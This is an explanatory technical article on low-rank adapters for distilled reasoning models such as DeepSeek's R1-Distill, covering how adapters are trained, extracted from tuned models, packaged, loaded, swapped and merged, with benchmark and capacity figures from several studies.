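# Low-rank adapters on distilled reasoning models: training, loading, swapping and effects on behaviour

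## Distilled reasoning models and low-rank adapters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and even a small model has more than a billion of them. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers make smaller reasoning models, called distilled reasoning models, by fine-tuning (further training) an existing open model on worked reasoning that a stronger model has written.

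A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the model's own weights. People train adapters to give a distilled model a specialist skill or to make it refuse harmful requests. Some adapters weaken refusal, intentionally or not. Much of the research on adapters for reasoning models uses a single model family, R1-Distill, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

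### From reasoning traces to a smaller model

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1. The company trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model samples several answers to a problem and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Partway through training, the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, partly from the training data of their earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3.

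The final set held 804,745 examples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Mathematics accounted for 395,285 of them and code for 211,129, together about three quarters of the set.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The student predicts each next token of the teacher's text, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. The text includes the teacher's chain of thought, so the student learns to write out long reasoning as well as answers. DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data, with examples of up to 32,768 tokens. The table gives each distilled model's base model and its percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

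| R1-Distill model | Built from | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

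The six models started from different kinds of models. The two smallest Qwen models began as mathematics models, and only the 70B model began as a chat model that already followed instructions. A result on one of them may therefore reflect the model it started from as well as its size.

Distillation also transferred some abilities better than others. The 1.5B model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3, but trailed it on GPQA by 33.8 to 49.9. For mathematics, at least, distilling from a strong teacher worked better than running RL on the small model directly. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled version of the same model.

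DeepSeek gave the distilled models no RL, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding it could improve them substantially. They therefore missed the further round of RL that rewarded R1 for helpful and harmless responses, which matters for the safety results discussed later.

### Successors, and what people use in 2026

R1-Distill is old for this field. NVIDIA released a direct successor, OpenReasoning-Nemotron, in July 2025, in sizes from 1.5B to 32B. According to Windows Report's *NVIDIA’s New OpenReasoning-Nemotron Models Make Advanced AI Reasoning Open to Everyone*, NVIDIA trained the models on five million samples from R1-0528, a later version of R1, and the 32B model scored 89.2 on AIME 2024.

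Individual developers have since made many more distilled reasoning models. On Hugging Face, where most open models appear, *Qwen3.5 27B Claude 4.6 Opus Reasoning Distilled* was trained on reasoning from an Anthropic model, and *Qwen3.5 27B GLM5.1 Distill v1* was trained on reasoning from the Chinese model GLM-5.1. A smaller model, *Qwen3.5-4B-KIMI-Distill*, was trained on 554,000 traces from Kimi K2.5. Both 27B models were distilled with low-rank adaptation, so their reasoning style already comes from a low-rank update. These descriptions come from the developers' own pages.

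The teacher models have changed too. *Stepwise-Querying* (October 2026) distils from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and its method needs only the solutions they show users, not their hidden reasoning.

Some recent models mix distillation with other training. iXBT's *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model, by on-policy distillation from its larger Inkling model, followed by two weeks of RL on programming tasks. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, whereas R1-Distill models were trained only to imitate finished text. Sina's VibeThinker-3B combines SFT and RL with self-distillation, which merges the skills from the separate training phases into one model. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses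 well* describes strong results in mathematics and code but weak results on GPQA, the same imbalance as in the smallest R1-Distill model. Experiments on R1-Distill cannot settle whether adapters behave the same way on models with an RL stage.

R1-Distill is still a common test bed. *TRACE* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on one task after another, used the 1.5B version in May 2026, and *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) trained adapters on an 8B distillation of R1 a month later. There is little evidence of use outside research. An undated listing, DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, gives about 650,000 downloads in 30 days, but downloads don't show how many people use the model. The hosting company SiliconFlow marks the same model as deprecated.

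### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes a vector x, a list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the network, and turns it into another vector, Wx. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes W and learns a separate correction:

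W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is then the same size as W, so the two can be added. The rank, r, is usually far smaller than d or k, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can have. At rank 1, for example, every column of BA is a multiple of a single vector. The method rests on Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

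The multiplier α/r is the scaling factor. The person running the training chooses α, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes.

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so BA is zero and adding the adapter does not change the model's outputs. Adapter training on a distilled reasoning model therefore starts with the model's reasoning intact.

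However, the two matrices can't both start at zero, because then neither would ever change. A affects the output only through B, so while B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero. B does get a gradient, because its input, Ax, is non-zero when A is random. The first training step therefore changes only B, and A starts to change at the second.

For a matrix with inputs × outputs entries, a LoRA update trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, where r is the rank (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has matrices that turn 1,536 numbers into 8,960, according to the configuration of a model that another developer derived from it (Hugging Face, *MiniMath-R1-1.5B / config.json*). Each has 1,536 × 8,960 = 13,762,560 entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (1,536 + 8,960) = 167,936 numbers instead, or 1.2% as many. At rank 1, it trains 10,496.

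Training also takes less memory, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains and none for frozen weights. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

### The parts of a layer that can carry an adapter

Qwen and Llama models are transformers, stacks of near-identical layers. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 28 layers. Each layer has two main parts, which together contain seven matrices, called projections, that LoRA can attach to.

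The first part is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The query projection produces a vector representing the information relevant to the current token, and the key projection produces a vector for each token to compare with that query. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value vector, produced by the value projection, contributes to the result. The output projection converts the result back to the layer's standard format.

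The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The gate and up projections each expand the token's vector, here from 1,536 numbers to 8,960. The network applies a fixed nonlinear function to the gate result and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the up result. The down projection then shrinks the product back to 1,536 numbers.

| Projection in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Inputs → outputs | Frozen weights | Trained at rank 16 |
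|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,536 → 1,536 | 2,359,296 | 49,152 |
| Key | 1,536 → 256 | 393,216 | 28,672 |
| Value | 1,536 → 256 | 393,216 | 28,672 |
| Output | 1,536 → 1,536 | 2,359,296 | 49,152 |
| Gate | 1,536 → 8,960 | 13,762,560 | 167,936 |
| Up | 1,536 → 8,960 | 13,762,560 | 167,936 |
| Down | 8,960 → 1,536 | 13,762,560 | 167,936 |

An adapter on all seven projections in all 28 layers has about 18.5 million trained parameters, roughly 1% of the model, and about three quarters of them are in the MLP. Few studies use the same rank and placement. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, adapted only the MLP in most of their experiments, at rank 1.

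### How researchers measure reasoning and safety

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on reasoning:

- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each year's set has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it.
- MATH-500 (or MATH500) is a set of 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The three largest R1-Distill models all score between 93.9 and 94.5 on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart.
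- GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level, and Diamond is its most carefully checked subset. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the 1.5B model's 33.8 is not far above chance.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and runs each one against tests. HumanEval+ is the same set with more tests.

Questions from old benchmarks may also have leaked into training data. DeepSeek removed matching passages from its own data, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that this cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected.

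The usual score is Pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Reasoning models give different answers on different attempts, so researchers sample k answers to each question and average the fraction correct across all questions. DeepSeek used 64 samples per question for AIME and GPQA. It avoided always taking the most probable next token, because long outputs then tended to repeat themselves and scores varied widely between versions of a model.

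Xue and Mirzasoleiman used eight samples per problem, or 240 answers across 30 problems. With that many answers, random sampling alone can give the AIME score a standard error of up to 3.2 percentage points. With 64 samples per problem, the maximum is about 1.1 points. A difference of two or three points on AIME between a model with an adapter and one without may therefore be due to chance, particularly if the study took few samples.

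Safety tests are scored differently, because a harmful request has no single correct response. StrongREJECT is a set of requests that a model should refuse, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 310 of them. BeaverTails covers 14 categories of harm. Researchers pass the model's responses to a judge, a second language model that labels each one safe or unsafe. A common choice is Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B. The score is the share of responses labelled safe, or the share labelled unsafe, so any mistakes the judge makes affect it.

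Readers have to check whether a higher safety score means a safer model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman define their safety score as the proportion of responses that the judge classifies as harmful, yet they describe the original model as having low safety and place the best results in the upper right of their charts. The score can also depend on which text the judge is given, because a reasoning model can work through a harmful request in its chain of thought and then decline in its final answer.

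As these experiments use them, both datasets test only how a model responds to plain harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. Detecting over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, requires a separate set of harmless questions. The datasets also don't show how well a model resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave out of their study.

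## How an adapter is made

People make most adapters by training them while the starting model stays frozen. They can also make one from a fully fine-tuned model by compressing the change in its weights into the matrices B and A.

### A training run, step by step

A training run has five steps:

1. Load the starting model and freeze its weights. The training program still uses them to compute outputs and gradients.
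2. Choose which matrices to adapt. The program attaches a new B and A to each one.
3. Set the rank, α and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves B and A.
4. Train B and A by SFT or RL.
5. Save B and A with a record of the settings, and leave out the frozen weights. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a rank-16 adapter on all seven projections takes up about 37 megabytes at two bytes per number. The whole model takes up at least 3 gigabytes.

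SFT works as it did when DeepSeek distilled R1, except that training changes only B and A. The loss, which measures training progress, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of the finished answer.

In RL, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying finished ones. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so it is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answers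 more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Much of the current advice on settings comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. Hugging Face's guide of the same title gives example settings based on it.

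| Setting | SFT example | RL example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Training data | OpenThoughts-114k | OpenR1-Math-220k |
| Matrices adapted | All linear layers | All linear layers |
| Rank | 256 | 1 |
| α | 16 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Answers sampled per problem | None | 8 |

The two examples differ most in rank. Hugging Face suggests rank 256 for SFT on datasets of ordinary size and ranks from 1 to 32 for RL.

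### Learning rate, placement and batch size

Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and fully fine-tuned the same models for comparison. They did not test R1-Distill. They tried a range of learning rates in every condition and compared the best results, since a single rate could have favoured one method. For SFT, they used the instruction-following dataset Tulu3 and the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3, and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. For RL, they used mathematics problems.

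With a high enough rank, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves on both SFT datasets. On a 1B model, high-rank adapters did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, but these differences may be random variation.

The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The ratio was 9.8 in a formula fitted to 14 Llama and Qwen models. Thinking Machines Lab has no good explanation for this. Its theoretical estimate of the ratio is the width of the model divided by 2α, which would give 24 for a model as wide as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at α = 32. But the measured ratio did not depend on width.

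For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, a ratio of 15 may work better, although the evidence for that is anecdotal. B starts at zero, so changes to A have little effect until B has grown, and a short run spends a larger share of its steps in this slow phase.

The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank r, because the scaling factor divides the product BA by r. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, each with the same expected update at the first training step, so dividing by r gives an average whose expected update doesn't depend on r. In longer runs the best learning rate did vary with rank, but by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

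Adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP alone, and adding attention to the MLP brought no further benefit. The number of trained parameters does not explain the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, MLP adapters at rank 128 learned better than attention adapters at rank 256, although they had slightly fewer parameters (0.24 billion versus 0.25 billion). The same pattern appeared in RL on mathematics problems and in a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few for each token. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the matrices with the most parameters have the most influence on early learning, and most of a model's parameters are in its MLPs. It advises adapting every layer. The choice of layers for refusal training raises separate questions, which a later section discusses.

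Batch size is the number of examples the program processes before each change to the weights. When training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. This is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training one matrix directly. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank over time. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem is easy to avoid. Hugging Face recommends staying below 32.

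LoRA also takes about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning needs about N² multiplications per token to compute the output, N² to pass gradients back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the gradient for the frozen matrix and adds 6Nr multiplications for B and A. For the query projection of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at rank 16, LoRA needs 69% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. This count excludes the comparison of each token with earlier ones, which can take a lot of computation when chains of thought are long.

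### When an adapter runs out of capacity

In the SFT experiments, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then learned more slowly, though their loss kept falling. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. Thinking Machines Lab interprets it as the adapter running out of room for what could be learned from the data.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters' storage capacity directly. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

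On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters on all layers stored 2.4 bits per trained parameter at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figures were still rising when training ended.

Placement also affected how much the adapters stored. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while attention adapters of about the same size stored 0.53. The attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

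The information in a training set is harder to estimate. According to Thinking Machines Lab, language-model data usually has a loss of around one bit per token, and the total loss over a first pass gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise the data. On that basis, DeepSeek's 804,745 distillation examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, contain up to 4.3 billion bits. A rank-16 adapter for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 18.5 million parameters and could hold about 37 million bits at two bits per parameter, less than a hundredth of that limit. This gap explains why Hugging Face suggests a much higher rank for SFT, but it doesn't rule out distilling with LoRA, because a model can learn from its training data without memorising it.

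### The information argument for reinforcement learning

The adapter's rank made almost no difference in RL. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically.

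Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because RL supplies so little information. Its MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each:

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 answers

If each answer provides one bit, the adapter has to store at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits, or about 19 times that maximum.

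The calculation assumes one bit per answer. A mark of right or wrong has two values, so it can carry at most one bit. The text of the answer is much longer, but the model wrote it, so it contains no new information about which answers are correct. GRPO and similar methods multiply a gradient computed from the text by the advantage, a single number per answer, so everything the model learns about correctness comes through that number.

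A mark can provide at most one bit. If a model answers 90% of problems correctly, the average mark provides about 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, the marks provide none. This limit applies to this family of training methods, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that other kinds of RL, such as training a model to predict its surroundings, could extract more information from each attempt.

To test what the limit means in practice, Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by SFT and by GRPO, using 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy. They then compared how well each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on with how well it predicted answers it had not seen, adjusting for differences in difficulty. The SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57.

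GRPO therefore does store some of its training data. The model already got most additions right, so it kept producing the correct answers and training kept reinforcing them in full. Tan and colleagues also tested information that the model would not have produced, by planting random codes in another training set. The model could learn these codes only by storing them. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 answers to the question matched it. SFT should therefore work far better than RL for adding new facts to an adapter.

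If capacity sets the rank that training needs, a reward that provides more information should need a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one mark per answer, one mark per reasoning step, or one score per token from a larger teacher model. Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning in all three cases. It scored 55.0% against 55.3% for full fine-tuning with one mark per answer, and 42.7% against 42.0% with one score per token.

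Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is wrong, but the experiment was too small to show this. Each run produced 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, that is close to what a rank-1 adapter can hold on a model of this size. Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.0 bits in each of its 1.15 million parameters, or about 2.3 million bits. The test also used only 100 problems, which leaves an error of about five percentage points. The choice of reward had a clearer effect than the rank. When the reward gave one mark per step, the model learned to write more and more steps until it stopped giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero at every rank and in full fine-tuning.

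### TinyLoRA

Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means training about 3 million parameters on an 8B model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one parameter for the whole model.

The method relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, which gives its size. TinyLoRA takes the two largest pieces of each frozen matrix and learns only how to recombine them:

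W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U and V contain the output and input directions, Σ contains the singular values, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the matrices in the model can share.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and chose the best learning rate for each adapter size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

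| Trained parameters | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. To reach the same accuracy as reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger, and it worked best with at least a million parameters.

The size of the RL gain is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate set of results, Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 88.2 for the same untrained model, taken from another team's work. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than four points. The gains were larger on harder tests. The average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning.

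Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs larger updates because it cannot separate what matters in an answer from what doesn't. A worked solution contains the steps that lead to the result and a particular wording and layout. SFT weights every token equally, so a small adapter uses much of its capacity on wording. In RL, the model writes new answers on every pass and the reward depends only on the result. Features that help to get the right answer repeatedly occur with high rewards, while differences in wording cancel out. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Tan and colleagues' measurements of what SFT and GRPO store.

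The TinyLoRA results also show that the limit of one bit per reward can be far higher than the amount an adapter stores. Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem and three passes, so the rewards could have provided up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. Most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers.

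If so, the result should depend heavily on the starting model, and it does. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen2.5's original training may have included similar problems. All the experiments were in mathematics, so they are weak evidence about adapters for other skills.

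An adapter with so few parameters can be trained without gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried different values for the TinyLoRA parameters, scored each set by the share of problems solved, and used a statistical model to choose the next set to try. On average across their 7B and 8B models, this search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. Accuracy here counts only the model's most probable answer to each problem, which the search could optimise directly and GRPO could not.

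### Evidence from R1-Distill models

None of these experiments used an R1-Distill model. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, and their results are less favourable to very small adapters. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. The average was 40.5 before this training, 42.5 with LoRA at rank 32, 44.9 with full fine-tuning and 46.6 with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They also report that rank-1 adapters and other very small updates held back reasoning.

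This conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that rank 1 is enough, but differences between the two studies could explain it. Yin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. If the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by a factor of ten, that rate was suboptimal for at least one of them, though it isn't clear which. Their batch size of 128 is also well above what Hugging Face recommends for LoRA. The starting model may matter too, because R1-Distill already writes long chains of thought and so may not have the easy gain that TinyLoRA found in Qwen2.5-Instruct.

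Yin and colleagues found one clear failure, PiSSA, which initializes B and A from the largest SVD components of the model's own weights. With it, the average score fell to 0.2. They conclude that RL conflicts with updates along these main directions. But TinyLoRA updates the weights along the same directions and trains well, so the cause may instead be PiSSA's initialization or the learning rate.

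For RL on an R1-Distill model, rank 16 or 32 is a safer choice than rank 1. At rank 32, an adapter on all projections of the 1.5B model has only about 37 million parameters. A fair test of rank 1 on these models would choose the learning rate separately for each rank, as Thinking Machines Lab did.

### Extracting an adapter from a fully tuned model

Sometimes a developer has already fine-tuned every weight of a model and published the result. Anyone who has both versions can turn the difference into an adapter without any training. For each matrix, they subtract the starting weights from the tuned weights:

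ΔW = W(tuned) − W(start)

They then apply SVD to ΔW and keep the r components with the largest singular values. The output directions of these components, multiplied by their singular values, form B, and the input directions form A.

*PHLoRA* (2025) formally describes this method, which needs no training data or gradients and produces an adapter that works in standard LoRA software. The saved adapter should have α equal to r, so that the scaling factor is 1 and the software adds BA at its original size.

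An adapter built from the r largest singular values of ΔW and their singular vectors is as close to ΔW as any matrix of rank r can be, measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 127, and a rank-2 adapter keeps 125, or 98%. If all four were equal, it would keep only half. A close match in the weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so the new adapter still needs testing.

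The best-known example for R1-Distill is an informal report that Vu posted online without peer review. He compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the same model after further training with GRPO, and concluded that the training had made only low-rank changes. He then extracted a rank-64 adapter, added it to R1-Distill and tested the result on AIME 2024. The scores are percentages, based on the model's most common answer among 8, 16 or 32 attempts at each problem.

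| Model | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.3 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 52.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| R1-Distill with rank-64 adapter | 58.8 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

According to Vu's summary, adding the adapter to the DeepSeek model yields a 2.3% improvement. But in the table, that figure matches the gap between the adapter and DeepScaleR at 32 attempts, while the gap between the adapter and R1-Distill is 6.6 points.

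On AIME 2024, 2.3 points is less than one problem, so the table doesn't establish that the compressed version is better than DeepScaleR itself. It does suggest that most of what DeepScaleR gained from RL can be kept at rank 64. The adapter may not account for all of that, because the tested model's label ends in "CopyOther", which suggests that Vu copied DeepScaleR's remaining weights unchanged. Much smaller adapters also work in RL. A rank-64 adapter on all seven projections has about 74 million parameters, 64 times as many as a rank-1 adapter.

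## How adapters are packaged, loaded and swapped

Training and extraction both produce B and A matrices. People usually save these matrices and later attach them to a model with PEFT, Hugging Face's open-source library for training and running adapters.

### What an adapter package contains

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the three files that PEFT saves:

- `adapter_model.safetensors` contains the trained B and A matrices. An alternative format, `.bin`, holds the same data but has known security vulnerabilities.
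- `adapter_config.json` contains the settings that PEFT needs to rebuild the adapter.
- `README.md` describes the adapter to other people. PEFT does not need it for loading.

Each saved matrix has a name that identifies its place in the model, for example as the A matrix for the query projection in layer 0. The configuration file contains the other information needed to load the adapter.

| Configuration entry | Meaning | If someone leaves it out |
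|---|---|---|
| `base_model_name_or_path` | Name or location of the starting model | The adapter still loads on a model that the user supplies |
| `revision` | Version of the starting model | Nothing records the exact version |
| `target_modules` | Matrices that carry the adapter | This entry is part of the required minimum |
| `r` | Rank | PEFT assumes 8, and loading fails if the saved matrices have another rank |
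| `lora_alpha` | α | PEFT assumes 8 and gives no error |
| `use_rslora` | Divide α by √r instead of r | PEFT divides by r and gives no error |

Mistakes in the last two entries are hard to notice because they change only the adapter's strength. For example, an adapter trained with rank 16 and α = 32 has a scaling factor of 32/16 = 2. If the configuration omits α, PEFT uses its default of 8, so the factor becomes 8/16 = 0.5 and the adapter runs at a quarter of its intended strength. If the adapter was trained with the √r rule, the correct factor is 32/4 = 8, but PEFT uses 2 when the file omits `use_rslora`.

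Hugging Face advises people who convert adapters from other formats to leave out entries they don't understand, and gives `use_rslora` as an example. Leaving out `use_rslora` is safe only if the original training did not use the √r rule.

### Loading an adapter

Loading takes five steps:

1. The user loads the starting model. Hugging Face advises using the same code as in training, so that settings such as numerical precision match.
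2. PEFT reads the configuration and looks for matrices whose names match `target_modules`. An entry can match the end of a name, so `q_proj` selects the query projection in every layer.
3. PEFT attaches a new B and A to each selected matrix, with the rank given in the configuration.
4. PEFT copies the saved numbers into the new matrices, using their names to pair them up.
5. PEFT makes the adapter active, so that it affects the model's output.

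Loading an adapter stops with an error if a saved matrix has the wrong shape, but if names don't match, the user may get only a warning. Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, originally warned about unexpected matrices in an adapter file but not about missing ones. Hugging Face's *[PEFT] Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter* added the second warning. That warning matters because B starts at zero, so any part of the adapter for which PEFT finds no saved weights has no effect.

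When PEFT loads an adapter, it does not check that the starting model's weights match those used in training. The adapter's configuration can omit the starting model's name, and the model's developer can change the files behind that name. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all have matrices with the same names and shapes, so an adapter trained on one loads on the others without an error. Some people do this deliberately, as the next section describes. Adapter users can prevent an accidental mismatch by recording the exact revision of the starting model and loading that revision every time.

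Swapping adapters between answers is simple. PEFT can hold several adapters in memory, and Hugging Face's LoRA documentation gives separate commands for choosing the active adapter, turning all adapters off and deleting an adapter. Two adapters can be active at once, which a later section covers.

Another option is hotswapping, which overwrites the active adapter's weights with those of a new adapter. According to Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters*, this should be faster than deleting one adapter and loading another. It also avoids recompiling a model that the user has compiled for speed.

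### Merged and unmerged adapters

An unmerged adapter stays separate from the model's weights, so for each adapted matrix the program computes Wx and (α/r)BAx and adds the results. Merging adds (α/r)BA to W once, before the model runs, and leaves an ordinary model with changed weights.

Merged models run slightly faster than models with a separate adapter. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a rank-16 adapter on all seven projections adds about 42 million parameters to 8 billion, so keeping it separate requires only about 0.5% more multiplications per token. The slowdown can be larger than 0.5%, because the GPU has to run extra small operations for every adapted matrix.

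An unmerged adapter can add substantial computation in mixture-of-experts models. When the adapter targets the expert MLPs directly, PEFT computes its contribution for every expert, including those the token is not routed to. Hugging Face recommends merging the adapter into the base model in this case.

Merging makes an adapter harder to remove. PEFT's `merge_and_unload` discards the separate adapter, and the saved result is as large as the whole model. `merge_adapter` keeps B and A in memory so the user can subtract the update later. Because of rounding, subtraction may not restore every weight exactly, so reloading the starting model is safer.

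Merging can also lose part of the adapter to rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If an adapter changes a weight of that size by less than 0.00006, the merged weight rounds back to its old value. An unmerged adapter avoids this loss because the program never adds the adapter's changes to the stored weights.

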